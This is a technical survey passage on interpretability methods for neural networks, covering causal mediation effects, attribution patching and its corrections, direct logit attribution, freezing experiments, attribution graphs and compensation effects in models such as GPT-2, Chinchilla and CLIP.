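*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first large application of these ideas to language models. The paper studied how GPT-2 associates occupations with gender. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The paper defined an effect as the proportional change in this ratio, here 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

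They called this the total effect because they treated the change of word as the cause. To get the direct effect for a given component, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the component at its value for "nurse". To get the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the component its value for "man". If we instead treat the component as the cause, the last experiment measures its total effect.

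One set of experiments used 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations. The average effect of changing the word was 112 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.12 in a version with random weights, so the bias came from training. Each "neuron" was a single number in a layer's representation of the occupation word. Changing 4 percent of the neurons together had as much effect as changing all of them.

Another set used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the candidate endings. Vig and colleagues changed "she" to "he" and patched only the attention weights, which changed how much each head attended to each position but not the information it copied from there. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small matched the effect of patching all 144. Many heads reduced the effect, so the contributions of the other 134 probably partly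 canceled out.

For heads, the direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which implies little interaction. The heads' separate effects also added up to within about 11 percent of their joint effect. The neurons' separate effects, by contrast, added up to only 4.0 in GPT-2 small, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons work synergistically.

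The choice of metric could produce much of that gap. A ratio of probabilities is the exponential of a logit difference, so contributions that add in the logits multiply in the ratio. If many neurons each raised the logit difference slightly, by a total of 4.73, the ratio would become 113 times as large, which is an effect of 112. Their separate effects would add up to only about 4.7. In the head experiments, the effects were small enough for the ratio to behave almost linearly, and the gap was also small. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other metrics, so some of the synergy may be real. The example is still a good reason to prefer logit differences when comparing separate effects with joint ones.

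### Causes that have substitutes

The total effect is the net consequence of one change in one context, so it is the right quantity for someone who plans to prune or edit a component. But a total effect near zero does not show that the component plays no part in producing the answer.

Mueller describes two ways a cause can go undetected. One is *overdetermination*, in which several causes act at once and each would be enough on its own. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle at the same moment, either rock alone would have broken it. Similarly, two neurons might each be enough to drive a third to its maximum response. Removing either one leaves the third at its maximum, so each has a total effect of zero, although removing both would silence it.

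Single ablations can also miss a component because of *preemption*, in which one cause keeps another from making a difference. In GPT-2, the name movers preempt their backups, so ablating components one at a time tends to miss the backups. Ablating a name mover usually still has a measurable effect, because the backups replace only part of its contribution.

Preemption is easier to deal with, since one can remove the components already found and search again. This doesn't work for overdetermination, because the first search finds no component to remove. Testing sets of components would work in principle, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and far too many larger sets to test. Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time. Another suggestion is to activate components where they are normally inactive, as well as ablating them where they are active. If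 both neurons in the example are off, switching on either one will show its effect.

It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several causes produce the same effect, their contributions usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, have since found something close to it inside attention heads. A head converts its attention scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose two positions have weights of 0.5 each and hold the same value vector. Suppressing one score shifts its weight to the other position, so the head's output stays the same unless both scores are suppressed.

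Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*. They found it in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 cases per input, depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together had more effect than the two separate ablations combined. They searched only among the most important 1 percent of attention weights and counted cases that met a similarity threshold. The count therefore shows that the pattern is common, but doesn't measure how much of a model's behavior depends on it. A single attention score is also a much smaller unit than the heads and layers that researchers usually patch.

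A component can also have no total effect because its influence does not reach the output. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, component A in a network may control component B, and B may affect the answer, even though A has no net effect on the answer.

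In such cases it helps to measure the effect on B instead of on the output. Mueller did this with a component that helps Pythia 70M, a small language model, continue numbered lists. An earlier analysis measured effects on the model's output and found no inputs to this component. Mueller used the component's own activation as the metric and traced it back to components that detect increasing sequences, then to ones that detect sequences of numbers in any order, and finally to ones that detect individual numbers.

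### Estimating effects from gradients

When there are too many components to patch one by one, researchers estimate the effects with *attribution patching*, which Nanda proposed in 2022:

estimated total effect = (c′ − c) · ∂Y/∂c

The gradient ∂Y/∂c is the rate at which the metric changes with small changes in the component's activation. It includes the responses of everything downstream, so the formula estimates a total effect rather than a direct one. Backpropagation computes the gradients for all components in one backward pass, so that pass and a forward pass on each prompt are enough to estimate the effect of every component.

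The estimate assumes that the metric keeps changing at the same rate from c to c′. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which this assumption hides important components.

The first is saturation, which mainly affects the queries and keys of attention heads. Suppose a patch lowers the score for one position, relative to the other positions, from 6 to −2. The attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But near a score of 6 the weight barely changes with the score (the slope is 0.0025), so the gradient gives an estimated drop of only 0.02. Kramár and colleagues correct this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the computation. For all the queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

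The second is cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose a component's direct effect is −3 and its indirect effect is +2.7, for a total of −0.3. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10 percent, at +2.97, the estimated total is −0.03, which is ten times too small, and the component drops far down the ranking. Compensation makes such cancellation likely, because it consists of indirect effects that oppose direct ones.

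Their remedy, *GradDrop*, sets the gradient through one layer to zero, which amounts to freezing that layer at its clean value. It repeats this for each of the model's L layers and combines the estimates:

GradDrop score = (1 / (L − 1)) · Σ_ℓ | estimate with layer ℓ dropped |

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer always gives zero. In the example, suppose the model has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Dropping that layer leaves only the direct effect and gives 3. Dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.03 as before. The score is 3.66/23, or about 0.16. This is still only about half the true total effect, but it is five times the original estimate, which may be enough to select the component for closer inspection.

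Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both corrections AtP\*. They tested GradDrop on neurons in Pythia-12B, using a pair of prompts about which countries Barcelona and Beijing are in. Plain attribution patching had badly underrated three neurons with large effects, and these moved up sharply with GradDrop. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused the underrating, it must have been between indirect routes.

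GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

They use the estimates only to decide which components to patch first. Patching a component shows whether its effect was overestimated, but it cannot find important components that were never selected. To limit this risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate how large an overlooked effect could still be.

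GradDrop finds components whose total effects the gradient underestimates, but it does not help when the total effect understates a component's role. For example, a component whose direct and indirect effects cancel exactly can get a high GradDrop score, but the patch that follows will show no effect, and the component will be removed from the list again.

### Where the remaining errors come from

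In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of attribution patching's error to how the later network responds to the patch, which is also what distinguishes a total effect from a direct one. To a first approximation, the error depends on curvature, meaning how much the gradient changes between c and c′. For neurons, they found that the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large as that of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse than no correction. Using the curvature of the whole network and splitting the patch into five steps cut the error by up to 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

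A different approach is to patch a few components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, observed that on a single prompt the errors for many components have the same sign. They measured a small sample of components, took the median error and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. On Gemma-2-9B this reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent, compared with using the same computing time to patch the components with the largest estimates. Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. On a factual-recall task, corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79 percent.

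Attribution patching may not approximate actual patching well in a new model, even if it has done so in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two methods in models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one of these models, π0.5, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.097, indistinguishable from zero. For changes to directions in the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any type of change, while actual patching gave a negative effect. Researchers using attribution patching on a new kind of model should therefore first check it against actual patching on a sample of components.

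### Separate effects and joint effects

The methods so far try to estimate what would happen if one component changed alone. Edin and colleagues argue that this is often the wrong target. When two positions in an attention head substitute for each other, the gradient for each score is close to zero. The general formula shows why:

∂Y/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

Here aⱼ is the score for position j, sⱼ is its weight, and gⱼ is the rate at which the metric changes with that weight. If all the positions with substantial weights contribute equally, the differences in the brackets are zero. The gradient is correct here, since changing either score alone has no effect.

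GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) changes backpropagation in three ways to approximate the effect of changing several things together. First, it flattens the attention weights when computing gradients, which brings in positions with different contributions and keeps the differences between contributions from vanishing. Second, it treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant, so removing one component does not increase the contributions of the others. Third, it halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if X = 3, the product of 4X and 5X is 180 and falls to 0 when X is removed, but the ordinary gradient gives an estimated drop of 360.

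Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a benchmark that scores how much of a model's performance a selected circuit preserves. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 0.93 for attribution patching of the connections between components and 1.56 for the best variant that averages gradients along a path between two inputs. On the IOI task in a small Qwen model, GIM even outscored exact patching of each connection, 2.02 to 1.21. In GPT-2 small, exact patching scored slightly higher, 2.30 to 2.24.

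An approximation can beat exact measurement here because the benchmark removes many connections at once, whereas exact patching measures the effect of removing one. GIM no longer leads on a second metric that ignores the sign of contributions, so part of its advantage may come from getting the signs right. Edin and colleagues also caution that GIM assumes every change affects all the interacting attention scores, which may not be true. The ordinary gradient better predicts the effect of changing just one attention score.

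*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) reports a similar conflict in small transformers, each with four layers and 20 components, trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. Ye ranked the components by the size of the gradients of their weights, and again by how much accuracy fell when each was ablated alone. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting. A weight gradient measures sensitivity to changes in the weights and does not depend on the difference between c and c′, so this is not a test of attribution patching.

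Ye calls components with large gradients but small ablation effects "Gradient Bloats". In the sorting models, removing one of them lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing all of a model's Bloats together lowered it by 43.8. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times greater than expected from the individual results, but this compares it with the average loss from removing a single component. Each model had three or four of these heads on average, and their separate losses would add up to about 11 points, so the joint loss is closer to four times the expected amount.

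Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components. The joint ablation suggests that single ablations also undervalue them, because the sorting models depended on the Bloats as a group. The large gradients were a better sign of this dependence than the small total effects.

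## Measuring the direct effect by freezing what comes later

A component's direct effect is its own contribution to the answer, without the later components' reactions that the total effect includes. Researchers can measure it by rerunning the network with every later component frozen, or calculate it from the component's output without an altered run. The two methods agree as long as the normalization before the logits is also frozen.

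### Two routes to one number

The shortcut is *direct logit attribution*, which reads off the term that a component adds to the logit difference. As before, c is the component's output and s is the divisor from the normalization. Let r be the final stream at the position of the prediction, and w the unembedding vector of the right answer minus that of the wrong one, with the centering and learned scaling of the normalization folded in. Apart from a constant, the logit difference is

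Y = r · w / s

The component's share of this, its attribution, is c · w / s.

Freezing leads to the same quantity. If c changes to c′ while every later output keeps its stored value, only one term in the sum that makes up r has changed, so the final stream is r + c′ − c. If s also stays at its stored value, then

natural direct effect = (r + c′ − c) · w / s − r · w / s = (c′ − c) · w / s

With zero as the replacement, this is −c · w / s, the attribution with its sign reversed. Any other replacement adds the attribution of c′ to this. McGrath and colleagues, who derive the result for a simpler form of normalization, note that the added term is usually negligible when c′ comes from a well-chosen alternative prompt. It is not negligible when c′ comes from a matched prompt with a different right answer. Suppose a name mover adds 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −2 when the names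 have swapped roles. Its attribution on the clean prompt is 2, but patching in the swapped value with everything later frozen changes the logit difference by −4.

One run of the model gives the attribution of every component. Together with the embedding's share, the attributions add up to the logit difference, but large terms of opposite sign can cancel in the sum. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) computed attributions to the predicted token's logit for individual neurons and individual channels of attention heads in 18 language models. The contributions against the predicted token were a median of seven times as large as the net contribution in its favor, so for a net of 1, the components would add 8 and subtract 7.

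This makes it hard to say how many components a prediction depends on. Counting by absolute contribution, Oskin needed between 3,000 and 200,000 components to account for a single prediction. Counting against the net contribution reduced this to dozens, and to 53 in the main model, which has the architecture of GPT-2 small. Part of the reduction is arithmetic, since contributions that add up to 8 quickly reach 90 percent of a net contribution of 1. An intervention gives better evidence for a small set. Oskin kept eight components at the position of the prediction, set all the other neurons and attention channels there to zero, and let the eight recompute. The model still produced the same token, whereas eight random components did not do so in any of 115 predictions.

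### When the normalization can respond

If the later components stay frozen but the divisor can change from s to s′, the logit difference changes by

(s / s′ − 1) · Y + (s / s′) · (c′ − c) · w / s

Rushing and Nanda (2024) derive this formula for a single logit in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. The first term comes from rescaling the original logit difference by the new divisor, and the second is the direct effect, slightly rescaled.

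Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 and the component contributes 1 of it. Removing the component shrinks the stream so that s / s′ is 1.05. The first term is then 0.05 × 3.5 = 0.175 and the second is −1.05, so the logit difference falls by 0.875 instead of 1. The normalization offsets part of the loss even though no later head or MLP has changed its output.

Either figure could reasonably be called the "direct effect". The strict definition requires freezing the divisor, because it is downstream of the component, and so gives −1. The convention a paper follows usually makes little difference, but it determines whether some neurons appear to matter at all.

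In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied such neurons in the last MLP layer. Earlier researchers had noticed that a few neurons there have unusually large output weights but barely affect the logits through the unembedding. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron should keep them only if they are useful. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that these *entropy neurons* work by changing the divisor. The last layer is a convenient place to test this because only the normalization and the unembedding come after it.

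They replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the absolute change in the model's loss. The loss is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. They did this over 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the divisor free to change (the total effect) and once with it frozen (the direct effect). For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was a small fraction of the total.

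In GPT-2 small, the unembedding matrix converts 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no influence on any logit. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in those directions. Their output makes the stream larger without favoring any token, and the normalization then divides everything by a larger number, s. If s grows by 10 percent, a logit difference of 3.5 shrinks to 3.18, and the odds fall from 33 to 1 to 24 to 1. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but the model becomes less confident.

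Direct logit attribution gives entropy neurons a score near zero, so a researcher using it alone would dismiss them. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. They ranked neurons by one minus the ratio of the direct to the total effect, which they treated as the fraction of the effect that passes through the normalization. Because both effects are averages of absolute changes, this number is not strictly a fraction, and it would be negative for a neuron whose direct effect the normalization offsets. It works here because entropy neurons have so little direct effect.

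Researchers can freeze a direction instead of a component or a divisor. Stolfo and colleagues also identified neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is in general. They measured these neurons' direct effects by holding fixed a direction that represents token frequency, and the direct effects again differed substantially from the total effects.

### Early components and erased outputs

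Direct effects also miss most of what early components do. McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, while the effects of the very last layers were almost entirely direct. We would expect this if early layers prepare information for later layers to use. Ranking components by direct effect therefore favors those near the end of the network, whatever the task.

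Even a large attribution for an early component is hard to interpret, because later layers may transform what it wrote. In Oskin's main model, a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths. The unembedding reads the residual stream in terms of tokens, but most layers do not write in terms of tokens. Oskin compared what components in the middle of the network write with what later components read. The two appeared unrelated (correlation −0.02) when the written side was expressed through the unembedding, but their correlation was 0.28 when both sides were expressed in terms of the receiving layer's own inputs.

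In some cases a later component removes an output altogether. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in GELU-4L, a small four-layer language model. They tracked how much of a component's output b remained in the residual stream a with the projection ratio

(a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if the stream contains all of the output and 0 if it contains none. For head 0.2, the ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there through the next layer, and dropped to 0.12 in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 91 percent of the output.

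To test whether those six heads were reacting to head 0.2, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the information that the six heads copy. The ratio after the layer's attention heads then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on that output being present in what the six heads copy.

Direct logit attribution counts the writing and the erasing separately. Janiak and colleagues compared the model's top two predictions across samples of its training text. Head 0.2 often appeared to favor one prediction strongly, while the erasing heads favored the other. For each unit that head 0.2 seemed to add, the erasing heads took away 0.61 on average.

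They then looked for prompts on which this would mislead someone. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Head 0.2 has a high attribution for "bottom" over "top", but this hardly changed when they gave the head unrelated text as input, so it isn't good evidence that the head uses the sentence's meaning. The attributions of four other heads, which were also high on these prompts, changed a great deal, as one would expect of heads that use the prompt.

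The test with unrelated text shows that head 0.2 favors "bottom" regardless of the context. That result alone would be compatible with the head giving the model a constant push toward that word, but the erasure shows that most of the push never reaches the output.

The attribution is still correct as a direct effect. Suppose head 0.2 adds 1 to a logit difference and the erasing heads subtract 0.9. If the erasing heads are recomputed after head 0.2 is removed, they no longer subtract 0.9, and the logit difference falls by only 0.1. If they are frozen, they still subtract 0.9, and it falls by 1. Freezing treats the erasure as a separate contribution that doesn't depend on head 0.2.

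This example involves one head in a very small model, but McGrath and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Chinchilla. Late MLP layers tended to lower the logit of the most likely token when an attention layer had promoted it, and lowered it less when that attention layer was ablated. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing on prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference averages out, and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution.

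### Clean values or chosen values

In a transformer with everything later frozen, the choice between clean values (a natural direct effect) and chosen ones (a controlled direct effect) matters less than the definitions suggest. If the later components are in state d, with divisor s_d, the effect of changing c to c′ is

(c′ − c) · w / s_d

The later outputs appear in both the altered and the unaltered sum and cancel out. The only trace of d is the divisor.

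The choice matters much more when part of the network can still respond. It also matters when the researcher freezes where a head attends but not what it copies, because the attention weight multiplies whatever the head copies. Suppose an early component writes something at the word "Mary", and a later head attends to that word with a weight of 0.6 on this prompt but 0.3 on average. Freezing the weight at 0.3 rather than 0.6 halves the early component's influence through that head.

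Clean values are better for explaining how the model produced a particular answer, since the head's weight on this prompt was 0.6. Chosen values are better for comparing what a component writes on different prompts, because if the weight is the same on every prompt, a difference in the effect cannot come from where the head attended.

Chosen values are also useful for questions about a network that someone intends to change. For example, an engineer who plans to replace several late heads with their average outputs needs to know what an earlier component will contribute after the replacement. Oskin's test with eight components is an extreme case, because it held all the other components at that position at zero. It showed that the eight could produce the token by themselves, but it didn't measure how much they contribute when the others are working.

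### Freezing only some of the network

Between letting everything respond and letting nothing respond, there are many intermediate choices:

| Frozen | Free to respond | What the result includes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything later | The total effect |
| Attention weights | MLPs, the information heads copy, normalization | Everything except changes in where heads attend |
| MLP outputs | Attention heads, normalization | Everything except responses by later MLPs |
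| All later heads and MLPs | Final normalization | The direct effect and the rescaling of the logits |
| Everything later | Nothing | The direct effect |

Freezing only some later components lets the others respond, but the measured effect does not have to lie between the direct and total effects. Suppose a component's direct effect is 3, its influence through later MLPs is −2, its influence through later attention heads is 1, and these add up. The total effect is 2. Freezing only the MLPs gives 4, which is larger than both the total and the direct effect.

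Partial freezing is most useful for testing whether an effect depends on a particular kind of component. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it to study how GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They took 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly and added random noise to the embeddings of each prompt's subject, such as "The Space Needle". This lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent.

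They then restored the clean residual stream at a single layer and position and let everything later recompute, a procedure they call *causal tracing*. As expected, restoring the stream near the end of the network, at the last word of the prompt, brought back much of the right answer's probability. Restoring it in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also raised the probability, by up to 8.7 percentage points on average, which was less expected. Restoring MLP outputs over ten neighboring layers at that token raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs the same way raised it by only 1.6.

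These are all total effects of the restored activations. They don't show whether a clean state in an early layer helps by itself or only because later MLPs process it further. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored the clean stream at each layer in turn while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. The corrupted run is the baseline in this experiment, so these are the values the MLPs would have had without the restoration. The procedure is therefore natural freezing, limited to one kind of component at one position.

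When the MLPs were frozen, restoring the stream in the lowest layers no longer had an effect, while restoring it in higher layers worked almost as well as before. Meng and colleagues concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers are essential for recalling the fact.

Part of this pattern would appear whatever the MLPs did, because fewer MLPs come after a state restored at a higher layer, so freezing them blocks less. The comparison with attention is more informative. The number of later attention layers shrinks in the same way, but freezing attention outputs at the same token produced no such transition between low and high layers.

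The same comparison helped to interpret a less clear result in GPT-J, a larger model with 6 billion parameters. Ordinary causal tracing also found strong effects in its earliest attention layers at the last token of the subject, which left open whether these layers help store facts. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) repeated the freezing experiment on GPT-J, and the results suggested that attention at that token was not an important mediator of factual recall. The early attention effect probably reflects the model assembling the subject's name from its tokens.

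### Attribution graphs

Freezing can also make the rest of a network simple enough to draw. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used freezing to build *attribution graphs*, which map how a model arrives at its output on one prompt. They studied a small 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Their method first replaces the MLPs with a trained substitute made of *features*. Only a few features are active at a time, and their meanings are usually easier to recognize than those of neurons. The method then freezes the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values on the prompt. It also adds fixed "error" terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, so its output exactly matches the original model's on that prompt.

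With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors:

contribution of feature A to feature B = A's activation × the connection weight from A to B

The connection weight includes every route from A to B through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but excludes routes through other features, which appear in the graph as chains of connections. Each connection is therefore a direct effect on another feature rather than on the model's output.

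For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph shows two main routes to "basketball". One runs from "plays" and "sport" through features that promote sports in general, and the other from the name through features related to basketball. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features at the start of either route, the model's output changed a lot, while the features on the other route changed comparatively little. This supports the idea that the routes work in parallel.

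The graphs' main omission is why the heads attended where they did. For example, one prompt mentions an Aunt Sally in its first sentence and breaks off after the word "Aunt" in its second, and the model continues with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attended to it because the word before it was "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the question and skips the step in which the model works out that 1945 is correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that they found many cases in which this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless".

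Their perturbation experiments could not have revealed the gap, because they also kept the attention weights frozen. They point out that such experiments are almost certain to confirm the individual connections, since the same fixed weights determine both the prediction and the result. A more informative test is whether the graph predicts indirect effects, in which suppressing one feature changes a second, which then changes a third. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first.

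When Ameisen and colleagues applied matching perturbations to the original model and to their frozen substitute, the changes were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences accumulated from layer to layer. The sizes of the changes diverged more than their directions, which the researchers suspect is partly due to the frozen normalization. The graphs also omit features that are inactive on the prompt, even if the answer depends on their being suppressed. In one circuit, for example, the model answers a question because features for a familiar name switch off features for "can't answer".

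*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, a follow-up by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), addresses the missing explanation of attention. If the streams at the query and key positions are both sums of features, a head's attention score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important pairs matched names and, more specifically, names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues steered the features for aunts' and uncles' names in the opposite direction, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic names for aunts.

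Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on between 3 and 10 percent of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention weights of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many. They suspect that the other heads otherwise compensate by attending to the word themselves.

The method explains each position's score, but the attention weights also depend on competition between positions. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because nothing else in the text scored higher. Kamath and colleagues can look up the scores at the other positions but have no automatic way to identify which ones mattered.

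### Second-order effects in CLIP

Sometimes neither the direct nor the total effect shows what a component does. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes this problem for neurons in an image model. CLIP converts images and texts into vectors in the same space, so you can classify an image by finding the description whose vector is most similar. Its MLPs contribute almost the same amount to the output for every image, so the direct effects of neurons are little help in working out what they detect. Ablating single neurons also reveals little, because other neurons compensate.

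Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured the part of a neuron's output that later attention heads pick up and pass straight to the model's output. Leaving normalization aside, this *second-order effect* is

Σ (neuron's activation at patch i) × (head h's attention to patch i) × (P · W_h · v)

The sum runs over all later heads h and all patches i of the image. The vector v is the neuron's output direction, W_h is the transformation that head h applies to what it copies, and P converts the result into CLIP's output space. The attention weights keep the values they had on the image. The formula freezes every route except those through exactly one later head, so it leaves out the direct route, routes through later MLPs, and routes through more than one head.

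The last factor is the same for every image, so a neuron's second-order effects tend to point in similar directions. Gandelsman and colleagues compared them with total effects (which they call indirect effects) for all the neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer CLIP model:

| Effect | Accuracy after replacing it with its mean | Variation explained by one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 52.3% | 11.0% |
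| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Averaging out the second-order effects reduced accuracy on ImageNet classification much more than ordinary ablation did. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute this to compensation, which can limit the damage only when later components are free to respond. But the larger drop does not prove that the second-order effect is the better measure of a neuron's role, because some later components may also respond to the neurons in normal operation, and the second-order effect leaves out those responses too.

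A stronger reason to take the measured effect seriously is that it led to correct predictions about the intact model. For each neuron, the effect was large on fewer than 2 percent of images, and a single direction approximated it with a negligible loss of accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues could therefore describe each neuron with a short list of words. The lists often contained unrelated concepts, such as ships and cars, so an image containing the right mixture of objects might confuse the model. They generated such images and ran CLIP on them with nothing frozen, and it often misclassified them.

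### States that the model never produces

Every frozen run combines activations that would not occur together. If the divisor is frozen while one component changes a lot, the divisor no longer matches the size of the vector it divides. If an output is removed while the components that erase it stay frozen, they still subtract it and leave a negative copy of it.

With everything frozen, this is mainly a problem of interpretation. Stored values replace the outputs of all later heads and MLPs, so only the final arithmetic uses the unusual stream, and the result exactly matches the formula for the direct effect.

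Partial freezing has another risk, because the components that remain free process the unusual stream. In the experiment by Meng and colleagues, the restored stream carried clean information about the subject, while the frozen MLPs added outputs computed from a noisy version of the subject's name. Later attention heads received both. This conflict, rather than the missing MLP computation, could account for some of the lost effect in the lowest layers. It probably does not account for all of it, because freezing attention did not cause a similar loss.

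The measured effect can also depend on which layers are frozen. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature, they calculated the new MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and held the outputs at those values. Suppose the feature is in layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5. A feature in layer 3 may respond to the change, but the MLP outputs in layers 4 and 5 will not reflect that response. If the range includes all the intermediate features through which the first feature works, the intervention cannot affect the model's output through them.

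When they suppressed groups of features, Ameisen and colleagues tried several ranges and chose the one with the largest effect on the output. This makes it easier to see whether an effect exists, but exaggerates its typical size. They also describe an alternative that recalculates the features layer by layer, which preserves knock-on effects within the range. However, each recalculation passes through the imperfect substitute for the MLPs, so errors can accumulate.

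## Comparing direct and total effects to detect compensation

Freezing leaves out the later components' responses and ordinary patching includes them, so subtracting one result from the other shows how large those responses are. Rushing and Nanda define compensation in this way:

compensation = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

The change in logit is the total effect of replacing the head's output, measured on the logit of the correct next token. Rushing and Nanda take the replacement from unrelated text, which usually has almost no direct effect on the token in question. If nothing later responded, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 would therefore lower the logit by about 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the compensation is

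−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

In the notation used earlier, this is Y(c′, D(c′)) − Y(c′, D(c)), the indirect effect with the component at its new value. If the logit in the example had fallen by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this case "downstream breakage", because later components do worse without the head's output.

The formula gives a net figure, so a result of zero does not rule out compensation. Suppose that removing the same head deprives one later component of information, which lowers the logit by 0.3, while a backup raises it by 0.3. The logit still falls by 0.5, just as it would if no later component had responded. The formula is also of little use for heads that work mainly through other heads. The S-inhibition heads have almost no direct effect to compensate for, so the difference between their total and direct effects mostly measures their normal influence on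 the name movers.

### Removing a whole layer

McGrath and colleagues came across compensation while trying to automate ablation studies. They prompted the 32-layer Chinchilla model with factual statements from the Counterfact dataset with the answers left off, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its output on 15 alternative prompts, and measured the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability.

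For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. This was unexpected because ablating a layer removes its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers, which would make the total effect at least as large as the direct effect. The two measures were also poorly correlated except in the last layers.

To find out why, they measured every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grows new heads. Adding up such changes, including the weaker erasure by late MLPs described earlier, gives

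compensatory effect = Σ (direct effect after the ablation − direct effect before it)

where the sum runs over all later attention and MLP layers. This builds the difference between total and direct effects from its parts, though it has no separate term for the normalization.

The compensatory effect was most predictable for attention layer 23, where a linear fit to the layer's own direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance across prompts. This percentage measures how consistent the compensation was, not how much of the damage it undid. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where later responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

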